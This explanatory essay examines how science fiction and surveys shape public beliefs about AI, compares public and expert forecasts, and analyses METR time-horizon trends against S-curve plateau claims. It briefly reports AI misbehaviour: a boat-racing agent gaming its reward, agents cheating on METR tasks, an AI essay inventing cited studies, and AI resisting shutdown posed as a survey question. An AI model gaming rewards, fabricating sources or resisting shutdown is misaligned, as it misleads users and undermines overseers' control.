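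Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without a prompt. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight referred to it anyway. Some had absorbed the plots of films they had not watched, and one said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Students could easily describe bad futures, and one could do it just by saying "Like the Matrix!" The good futures they described were vague or close to the present, with robots that cook and wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "imagination gap".

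Most of the students did not expect the film plots to happen. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. The rest typically thought the films exaggerated something true. Those who thought the dark futures were partly possible usually expected them in 100 to 200 years. A few reacted against the gloom and became more optimistic about AI.

The interviews support Yudkowsky's argument better than his own recollections did. He warned that a film can set the starting point for people's thinking even when they don't believe it, and one student described this happening to her. She first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, then decided on reflection that things probably wouldn't go that way. Vicsek and Pinter also point out that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film. The students' long timescales show how this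 could happen, since someone who expects loss of control only in the 22nd century sees no reason to worry about it now.

The sample is small, young and educated, and the researchers asked for extreme futures, the kind films usually show. The study also can't show that films caused the gap. Harm may be easier to imagine than contentment, and screenwriters may write dark films for that reason.

According to Pintér, an older British study by Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger found a similar detachment. In 20 focus groups on new technologies such as stem cell research, people often used science fiction ironically or as a quick illustration, but seldom as a source of facts. Kitzinger later argued that scientists use science fiction as an alibi, because blaming films for the public's fears lets them dismiss those fears without debating them. But films do not explain the fears about autonomous weapons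 that Carpenter found.

Pintér, who also worked on the Budapest interviews, concludes that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its effects depend heavily on context. He finds few experiments and no studies that follow people over the long term. Cultivation is supposed to take years, so nobody can tell whether it happens without long-term studies.

### The beliefs that researchers seldom measure

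Most of this research measures whether people like, fear or support AI. These attitudes don't show whether people misunderstand AI, since someone can understand it well and still oppose it. To show that films cause misunderstanding, researchers have to ask questions people can get wrong, such as what form AI takes, what drives it, what it can do or how soon it will develop.

None of the experiments compared viewers' beliefs with a list of what AI systems could do at the time, so it is largely untested whether films make people overrate or underrate AI's abilities. A few studies come close. Nader and colleagues asked what people count as AI. Appel and colleagues measured how clearly students pictured a robot, but not how accurately. Hou and colleagues asked people when AI will match doctors and teachers, but they varied the wording of a text instead of showing a film.

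Most of the evidence also predates ChatGPT, including all the surveys in the table and Bingaman and colleagues' experiment. Few people had talked to a capable AI by then, and many had little besides films to go on. In the first round in Budapest, students often assumed that AI would not create real art for the foreseeable future. By the second round that assumption had largely disappeared, and some students worried that AI was already moving into the arts. Their own use of ChatGPT and image generators is a more likely reason for this change than any film. Vicsek and Pinter found that students in the second round generally relied less on science fiction. Some thought their experience with AI showed that the films exaggerated, while others found the films more plausible because AI could already talk so fluently.

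*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* compared Americans' views of the field in 2024 and 2025 and found that they had not improved as more people started using AI. The study does not establish whether media exposure causes those views.

### A study that could answer the question

A better experiment would need many more people than Appel and colleagues had. If *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, each group needs about 16/*d*² people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold. An experiment with 28 people per group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.75 or more, which is very large for a film. Detecting an effect as small as Bingaman and colleagues' 0.17 takes about 550 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,600.

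Suppose researchers randomly assigned 6,400 adults to watch one of four programmes in weekly episodes over ten weeks. One group would watch a drama in which an AI takes over, another a drama with a helpful AI, and a third an equally gripping drama with no AI. The fourth would watch a documentary that makes the same factual claims as the takeover drama, to separate the effect of the story from that of its information. The researchers would record everyone's chatbot use beforehand and compare the groups as originally assigned, including people who stopped watching. Excluding those people would reintroduce self-selection, because the people who finish a series about AI are probably the ones who like the subject.

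The questions would need right answers, so researchers could test current AI systems on twenty tasks, such as booking a trip or folding laundry, and then ask participants which of them AI can do. They could also ask which tasks AI will manage within a year, and score those answers a year later. To measure beliefs about AI's motives, they could ask why an AI system might resist being switched off, and count how many participants answer that it hates humans rather than that it has a task to finish. Researchers could put all these questions in a general survey about technology so that participants wouldn't connect them with the programme.

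The timing of the answers would help distinguish the explanations. Participants would answer after the second episode, after the tenth and a year later, and before each round, a random half would see a picture from their programme. If only the people who had just seen the picture changed their answers, ease of recall would be enough to explain the effect. If the most absorbed viewers changed most and the change lasted, that would support transportation. A gradual change from the second episode to the tenth would suggest cultivation, although ten weeks is short for a process that is supposed to take years.

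Even this experiment would have a flaw that is hard to fix. Nearly everyone in the group that watched no AI drama would already know the takeover story, as did the student who had never seen *The Terminator*. The experiment would therefore measure only the effect of one more series. A result of zero could mean that such stories have no effect, or that they had already influenced the participants long before the study began.

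## Where public beliefs about AI depart from what it can do

Judging whether a belief about AI is accurate requires a current account of what AI can do, and any such account goes out of date within months. In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, appeared that had been made with AI. In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the limits of computation. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. AI agents also often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They do less well where success depends on somebody's judgement. On a test of whether a project's maintainer would accept a change to its program, the best score in Anthropic's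 *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is 49.1 per cent.

A belief about the AI of 2024 is an error only if it was wrong in 2024, so answers to older polls should be compared with what AI could do at the time. Most polls don't allow this comparison because they ask how people feel about AI, and someone who knows exactly what it can do could give any answer. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) describes an October poll in which 64 per cent agreed that AI is developing too fast.

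### Robots, calculators and chatbots

The best record of what people thought AI was before chatbots is a British survey published in 2019. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, questioned 1,078 people and asked the 85 per cent who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42 per cent described computers doing something like thinking, learning or deciding, which the researchers counted as plausible, and 25 per cent mentioned robots. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, two of them *The Terminator*.

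The 42 per cent figure slightly overstates the public's understanding of AI because it excludes people who gave no description. It amounts to about 24 per cent of the whole sample, though some of those excluded could presumably have described AI. Cave and colleagues considered "robots" a less accurate answer because many robots aren't intelligent and AI doesn't need a body. They worried that people who picture armed robots will overlook biased algorithms.

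Recent polls don't repeat the question, so it is hard to say how common this error is now. It has probably become rarer, because more people have used an AI that has no body. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found that 65 per cent of American adults had used a large language model in the week before their May 2026 survey, up from 52 per cent in early 2025.

Using a chatbot doesn't teach people how it works, and they may replace the science-fiction robot with another wrong picture. Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *What does the public think about AI?*, found that many Americans thought AI models had the strengths of an ordinary computer. They believed the models were good at maths and had perfect memories, but were weak at common sense and at sounding sympathetic. Dupont and colleagues called this almost the opposite of the truth, which was reasonable in May 2024,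 when language models wrote kind letters easily but made mistakes in arithmetic. AI has since become extremely good at maths, so the belief about maths is now correct.

### Acting on its own

The British respondents also judged eight claims about the future, four hopeful and four fearful. One of the fears, which Cave and colleagues labelled "Uprising", was that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us. Forty-four per cent of respondents had heard this claim before. On scales from 1 to 10, 45 per cent placed themselves at the concerned end and 7 per cent at the excited end, while 30 per cent thought it likely and 16 per cent unlikely. Only about a fifth expected it to affect them in their lifetime. More people, 51 per cent, were concerned that machines would replace humans in jobs and relationships.

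Despite its label, the claim doesn't mention an uprising, so one respondent may have imagined Skynet and another a very good planning program. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) is ambiguous in the same way. It reported in September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. "Acting on their own" describes both a machine that hates us and OpenAI's boat-racing agent, which left the race to circle for points and rammed other boats along the way. Neither survey shows which kind of AI respondents had in mind, so neither can show how many people misunderstand what drives AI.

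Specialists disagree about how serious the danger of an AI takeover is. Christiano and Hinton think it is serious, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't. Fearing a takeover is therefore not a mistake in itself, but people are mistaken if they expect one only because they think machines will wake up and resent their makers.

*AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Anthis and colleagues in which about 20 per cent of a representative sample of American adults judged that sentient AI already exists. In another study, most users were willing to attribute at least some consciousness to GPT-3, a voice chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner. Their willingness to include the vacuum cleaner suggests that they set a low bar for consciousness. People still attribute much less sentience to AI than to living things.

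Comșa, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives good reasons not to mark the 20 per cent who believe AI is conscious as wrong. Scientists have no accepted theory of consciousness even for humans, and two current theories can imply opposite conclusions about the same machine. A chatbot's denial is weak evidence, because developers train it to answer that question in a particular way. Most experts doubt that present systems are conscious, so the 20 per cent are more confident than the evidence allows, as is anyone who is certain of the opposite. People who believe AI is conscious don't always trust its abilities. Comșa mentions one study in which they seemed less willing to take its advice.

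### Professors, programmers and therapists

Answers about AI's ability are easier to check, at least when they concern a specific task. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a poll from August 2025 or earlier, YouGov asked Americans to compare AI with professionals in various jobs. The table combines "much better" with "somewhat better" and "much worse" with "somewhat worse."

| Task | AI better | About equal | AI worse | Not sure |
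|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 23% | 22% | 12% |
| Creating software | 29% | 24% | 27% | 20% |
| Scientific research | 24% | 20% | 39% | 17% |
| Diagnosing illness | 20% | 21% | 43% | 17% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 15% | 54% | 14% |
| Therapy | 11% | 14% | 58% | 17% |

People sensibly rate AI highest at work that consists of text and lowest at work that needs a body or a human relationship, an order they would be unlikely to learn from films about robots. It is harder to judge whether they rate its abilities too high or too low. In 2025, AI could already write a short program faster than most professionals but couldn't run a large project, so all three answers about software were defensible. Judging the answers about driving would require comparing crash records on similar roads.

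In a newer poll with vaguer questions, YouGov asked 1,110 American adults in July 2026 whether AI thinks better or worse than various people. Compared with the average person, 33 per cent said better, 29 per cent worse and 25 per cent about the same. For the average college professor, 30 per cent said better and 29 per cent worse, and for the average computer programmer, "better" led by two points. All these gaps are within the poll's margin of error of about four points. Respondents' opinions of the humans also affected their answers. 52 per cent said AI thinks better than Donald Trump, and supporters of each party were harsher about the other party's intelligence.

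In a YouGov survey, 44 per cent said AI was better than humans at factual questions and 18 per cent said it was worse. For complex reasoning, 33 per cent said better and 28 per cent said worse. For creativity, 25 per cent said better and 37 per cent said worse. Heavy users rated AI higher on all three. They may have learned this from experience, or people who already thought highly of AI may use it more.

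The 28 per cent who thought AI was worse at complex reasoning answered before the autumn's proofs, and many had probably seen a chatbot fail at something easy. Neither fact does much to justify doubts about AI's mathematical ability by the end of the year. Pollsters were also behind on mathematics. On 21 November, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) still asked in the future tense whether AI would solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. Two months earlier, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, had accepted that AI could now solve major problems.

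People may also judge AI's work by what they already think of AI. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked participants to rate the reasoning in two texts on the same topic, one by AI and one by a person, without telling them which was which. The 80 participants who were first taught logic rated the AI text 3.46 on average and the human text 3.78. The 49 who were not taught logic rated them 3.56 and 4.20, and only this second gap was clearly significant. At least nine in ten people in each group identified the AI text anyway.

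Cun and colleagues conclude that ratings followed people's existing views of AI, which is plausible, but their evidence is weak. Participants praised the text they preferred and criticised the other, but anyone explaining a preference does that. In a second round, the researchers compared ratings with answers to a 23-question survey of attitudes. They couldn't assign those attitudes at random, and a reader who finds an AI essay weak may think less of AI as a result. The study also used only one pair of texts, and the human one may simply have been better. A better test would give everyone the same essay and name AI as the author on half the copies.

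Readers who preferred the AI text did overestimate it in one respect. They praised it for citing relevant studies, but the AI had made those studies up.

The experiment also suggests that people underrate their ability to tell AI text from human text. In another wave of YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, only 27 per cent of Americans thought they could always or usually do so. The comparison is rough, since Cun's participants saw the two side by side and half would have been right by guessing.

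### Eight-hour tasks by 2037

The public's errors about timing are the easiest to measure, because a few researchers have asked people to predict dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who regularly make forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, asks the same questions of the public and of superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

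The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Participants estimated when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. They also estimated how long a task AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the research group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

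The public's two answers are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 hours to 3 by December adds 1.5 hours in a little over eight months. At that constant rate, AI would reach eight hours in the spring of 2029, but the public said 2037. So the tendency to project exponential growth as a straight line can't explain the late date by itself. People may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may never have compared their two answers. The experts' 2030 is also later than a straight line through their own figures, but only by a year or two.

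Experts and the public were both wrong about AI's prospects in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 1,022 members of the public, in August and September 2025, about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a large reward. Experts gave AI a 10 per cent chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, rising to 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. The public's figures were similar. Events with a 10 per cent chance do happen, so the outcome alone doesn't prove that the forecasts were bad. Some participants also gave low figures because the rules require a two-year wait after publication before anyone can receive a prize. Others wrongly thought that AI lacked the necessary creativity.

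Over the panel's first three rounds, in 2025, the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71 per cent of cases and more in 21 per cent. Experts can also be wrong. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants in an earlier tournament underestimated how well language models would score on several tests. If experts tend to underestimate progress and the public expects even less, the public's error is larger than the gap between its forecasts and the experts'.

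People give much earlier dates when the question is vague. In the 2024 poll by Dupont and colleagues, 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s. About 20 per cent of the adults in the Anthis study thought human-level AI was already here. In spring 2026, the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. But their definition required AI to beat a professional in the top tenth at nearly all the useful mental work in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Someone who thinks "human level" means holding a good conversation can reasonably say that AI has already reached it. These answers therefore don't show that the public expects faster progress than experts do.

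### Gaps that nobody can mark yet

The best-known comparison of expert and public views on AI is mostly about the distant future. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. They found that 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. More of the public than the experts expected fewer jobs overall (64 per cent against 39), but more of the experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers (62 per cent against 33).

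Nobody can settle these questions before the 2040s, and "positive" depends on what a person values. The experts had written for or spoken at AI conferences, so many of them have a stake in the field. They were also divided, with 63 per cent of the men expecting a positive effect compared with 36 per cent of the women. Experts and the public hardly differed on some present problems. About two-thirds of each group were highly concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information, and 55 per cent of each about biased decisions.

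In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked much the same question about AI's effect on the country. Among its experts, 57.5 per cent were positive, almost the same as in Pew's survey, but so were 42 per cent of its public sample, compared with 17 per cent in Pew's. Opinion may have changed, though Roser's surveys show little sign of it. A more likely reason is that the institute's public sample consists largely of unusually engaged people who had taken part in earlier research. Weighting by age or income can't correct for their greater interest in AI, and the 2037 forecast came from the same sample.

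### Which way the errors run

The evidence favours the view that the public underrates how soon AI will gain new abilities, provided that the question names a task and a date. Many people seem to have noticed this themselves, since 51 per cent of Americans told Dupont and colleagues in 2024 that AI was developing faster than they had expected. In an undated American poll by Public First, only 29 per cent thought AI would be able to produce a new scientific discovery within ten years. AI has already done so if a mathematical proof counts as a discovery.

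People both overrate and underrate what AI can do. They overrate it when a fluent answer hides a fault, as with the invented studies, and they probably underrate it when they don't see its best work. Few people read an AI's proofs or watch an agent work on a program all day. Most see the chatbot on their phone, which may be an older or cheaper model. If AI is not conscious, people who believe it is are also overrating it, but nobody can show that they are wrong.

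Survey data are weakest on the two errors that critics most often blame on films, which concern what form AI takes and why it would take over. The only good survey on AI's form predates ChatGPT, and the polls on takeover don't cover people's beliefs about why a machine would do it. Nearly all the recent figures come from the United States, so they are weak evidence about a country like Japan, where stories more often portray machines as friends.

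## Whether AI progress follows an exponential or is levelling off

The public's median forecasts imply fewer than one and a half doublings of AI's time horizon between the end of 2026 and 2037, which makes sense only if progress is about to level off. The debate about this relies mostly on a chart METR introduced in March 2025, which plots each model's time horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line, which fits either exponential growth or the early part of an S-curve.

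### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher usually estimates the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about a project than someone who works on it every day.

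Next, METR runs an AI agent on each task several times and marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, after checking for runs in which the agent cheated. Finally, it fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task and *p* is the AI's chance of completing it. METR chooses the *h* and β that best match the AI's passes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in the brackets is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

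Suppose that β is 1, *h* is 60 minutes and the logarithms are natural. For a 240-minute task, log 60 − log 240 is about −1.39, so *p* is 1 / (1 + e^1.39) = 1/5, or 20 per cent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the 80 per cent horizon as *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is 15 minutes here. If β were 0.5, the 50 per cent horizon would still be an hour, but the 80 per cent horizon would be under four minutes. Real models can have gentle slopes like this. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of only a little over one hour.

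A one-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. The AI's chance of success also varies among one-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

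### From seven months to under four

In March 2025, METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Estimates based on newer models show faster growth. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year and 185 days for 2024, compared with about 210 historically. By November 2026, the estimated doubling time was about 3.6 months, or about 10-fold growth a year.

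METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, shows how much the answer depends on the tasks and the starting year. METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and made new estimates for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

| Task set | Models released since | Doubling time | Confidence interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 | 3.6 times |
| Old | 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 | 4.6 times |
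| Old | 2024 | 109 days | – | 10 times |
| New | 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 | 6.9 times |
| New | 2024 | 89 days | – | 17 times |

Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the change in tasks. For models released since 2023, switching to the new tasks shortened the doubling time from 165 days to 131. Two versions of GPT-4 did worse on the new tasks than on the old ones, and GPT-5 did better, which made the trend line steeper. But the doubling time on the old tasks alone also gets shorter when the trend is measured from a later year, so the new tasks can't explain all of the acceleration. The figures for models released since 2024 have no confidence intervals and are based on fewer models. The recent data reasonably support a doubling time of three to five months.

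Press accounts sometimes mix up these estimates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original plot's finding as four months, when it was seven.

### Too few long tasks

The horizons are less certain than the doubling time. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only five of which had measured human times, and no task was longer than 30 hours. Opus 4.6 could do so many of these tasks that METR had few left to find its limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the estimate of 12 hours. The top of that interval is more than twice the length of the longest task. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set.

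Technical choices also affect the estimate. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR counted those failures as passes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model now had more passes. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it reached 50 per cent at a longer task length. Excluding publicly available tasks lowered the estimate to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

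An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size shifts a forecast by a little over four months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks seem too short and could change the doubling time.

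A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may also be a bigger step for AI at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 60 minutes in February 2025, so the chart may overstate how much models improved between those dates. This can't explain the growth over the following year, when the best horizon rose from one hour to about twelve.

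### An S-curve with a ceiling of about three hours

The University of Pennsylvania S-curve that the Foundation for American Innovation gave as an example of exponential blindness was a fit to METR's data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took 15 models, each among the best when it came out, and fitted this S-curve to their horizons:

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

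Here *d* is a model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the curve is and when it rises. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. If that was right, the horizon was already growing by less each month.

The inflection date also gives a rough ceiling for this curve, because an S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's estimates on the old tasks were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. A curve that passes close to both has a ceiling of about 200 minutes.

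Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that gives a reason for a plateau. It multiplies a model's base ability, which comes largely from more training data and larger models, by a boost from reasoning, meaning training to work through problems step by step:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

One model multiplies two S-curves, one for base ability and one for reasoning. In the fitted version, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would do so in June 2026. Their product stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off. This model is more interesting than the simple S-curve because it identifies which gains are running out and its forecast can be checked after that date.

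Ge and colleagues compared the curves by averaging the squared differences between each curve and the measured horizons. The average was 27 for the simple S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. With horizons in minutes, those averages correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

This result favours the S-curve less clearly than it seems to, because squared error in raw minutes (or hours) depends mostly on the newest models, which have the longest horizons. Suppose a curve gives 10 minutes for a model whose horizon is 5. It is wrong by a factor of two and adds 25 to the sum of squared errors. If it gives 140 minutes for a model whose horizon is 175, it is only 20 per cent too low but adds 1,225. Minimising this sum therefore produces a curve that passes close to the last few points, even if it misses the early ones by large factors. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the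 horizons, where an error of a factor of two counts the same at 5 minutes as at 175.

Ge and colleagues therefore judged METR's line by a quantity METR had never tried to minimise. They also scored the curves on the same 15 models they had used to fit them, and the S-curve has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. Their model of base ability and reasoning scored 204, much worse than the simple S-curve, partly because they had fitted it to passes and failures rather than to horizons.

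The paper's stated aim was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to make a rigorous forecast. It calls continued exponential growth plausible and says that data alone can't rule out either view. Its conclusion that the increase "is not exponential" therefore goes further than its argument allows.

METR considered an S-curve but rejected it, partly because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. It adds that when only the early part of an S-curve is available, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, including 200 minutes, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling.

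### How later models compared with the curve

The 200-minute ceiling was already doubtful when the preprint came out in February 2026. The previous December, METR had estimated a horizon of 289 minutes on the old tasks for Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models. The interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone could not refute the curve.

Opus 4.6's result did refute the simple S-curve, since even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is far above the curve's ceiling. METR's May 2026 figure for the Mythos preview's 80 per cent horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. By then, AI was succeeding 80 per cent of the time at tasks nearly as long as the ceiling, the length at which the curve implied it would never succeed more than half the time.

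Opus 4.6 was also well ahead of the original exponential, which doubled every seven months. Cotra, who works at METR, had calculated that this trend would take the time horizon from about five hours to somewhat less than 20 by the end of 2026. Within weeks it was at 12 hours. The early 2026 results therefore count against a seven-month doubling time as well as against a plateau.

They are much less useful for testing the model of base ability and reasoning, which predicted a plateau only after July. The best evidence from after that date is METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in whose title Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. They used much longer and more open-ended tasks than before, and Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially,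 although models did worse where a task needed judgement. This is only moderate evidence against a plateau from July, because less than five months had passed and METR had changed the tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the horizons OpenAI and Google see in their own work are far shorter and grow more slowly, which raises the separate question of what METR's tasks leave out.

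### How long an unexplained trend should last

The blogger Scott Alexander used the Pennsylvania forecast as his main example of a common mistake. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he accepts that exponential growth must end but argues that it doesn't have to end just when someone analyses it. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly expected the same of solar installations, but both trends continued. However, Alexander chose these examples because the forecasters were wrong, and someone arguing the opposite could choose Brooks's iPod example.

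His more general argument is about what to expect from a trend that nobody understands. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that such a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. Suppose a trend will last *L* years in total and someone comes across it at a random moment, when it is *T* years old. The fraction of its life that has passed, *T*/*L*, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend has more than *t* years left if that fraction is below *T*/(*T* + *t*), so:

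chance of lasting at least *t* more years = T / (T + t)

Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. It has a 7/9, or 78 per cent, chance of lasting at least two more years and an even chance of lasting at least another seven.

The same formula can be used to estimate the chance that the next three doublings will happen, which Marcus's baby comparison left open. Three doublings at seven months each take 21 months, and the formula gives a seven-year-old trend an 80 per cent chance of lasting that long.

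But the result depends heavily on when the trend started, and Alexander himself calls 2019 a somewhat arbitrary choice.

| Starting point | Age of the trend | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Start of METR's chart, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 3 years | 40% |
| First reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

Someone who treats AI as part of a sixty-year fall in the cost of computing gets a 3 per cent chance that the trend will change. The later dates in the table are easier to defend for a forecast that uses the current doubling time. If horizons doubled every seven months at first and now double in under four, the seven-month trend has already ended in an acceleration, and the faster trend is only two or three years old. Lindy's law gives the chance that a trend will change but doesn't distinguish a plateau from another acceleration, so even the 22 per cent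 is not the chance that AI levels off.

The formula also assumes that people observe a trend at a random point in its life, but they don't. METR began charting time horizons once AI agents could do useful work, and people write essays about a trend after it has become dramatic. If people tend to notice trends late, Lindy's law overestimates how much longer those trends will last.

Alexander offers Lindy's law only for cases of complete ignorance, and he agrees that understanding the process is better. An engineer who knew how fast a ramjet could fly would have forecast air speed records better than someone who knew only how long the records had been rising. AI forecasters aren't completely ignorant either. They know roughly what data centres cost, even if they can't say when researchers will stop finding new training methods. Alexander challenges anyone who expects a plateau to either model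 the process or accept Lindy's law. Ge and colleagues' model of base ability and reasoning is a simple attempt to model the process, but it can't predict the next invention.

### Several S-curves in a row

Progress can stay exponential even if each technology behind it levels off. Suppose one training method makes the horizon 16 times as long over two years and then stops helping, and another does the same over the next two. The horizon will have doubled every six months on average for four years. If the methods overlap, a chart of their combined effect may look like a smooth exponential.

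Alexander gives the air speed record as an example. Three or four generations of engine, including propellers and turbojets, each improved and then reached a limit, but the record kept rising as engineers replaced one with the next. It stopped rising at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, when nobody had enough reason to pay for another generation.

Ge and colleagues prove a mathematical version of this. They multiply together *k* S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced in time. Before the first inflection point, all *k* curves are growing and the product grows like e^(*kx*), where *x* is time. Each curve that levels off lowers the growth rate by about one. With four curves, the rate falls from about 4 to 3, 2, 1 and, after the last inflection point, zero. Growth from a fixed set of technologies therefore keeps slowing, even while it remains fast. The growth rate stays constant only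 if new technologies start improving about as often as old ones level off.

METR's doubling times have shortened since 2023, so on this account at least one new source of growth must have arrived, and reasoning is the obvious candidate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by rewarding answers that a computer has verified. If this training explains the acceleration, growth should slow when its benefits run out, unless developers have found another source of growth by then.

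AI may help researchers find the next training method. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If AI brings new methods sooner, their S-curves will follow each other more closely and growth could become faster than exponential. But each new method may be harder to find than the last, in which case AI's help might only keep growth at its present rate.

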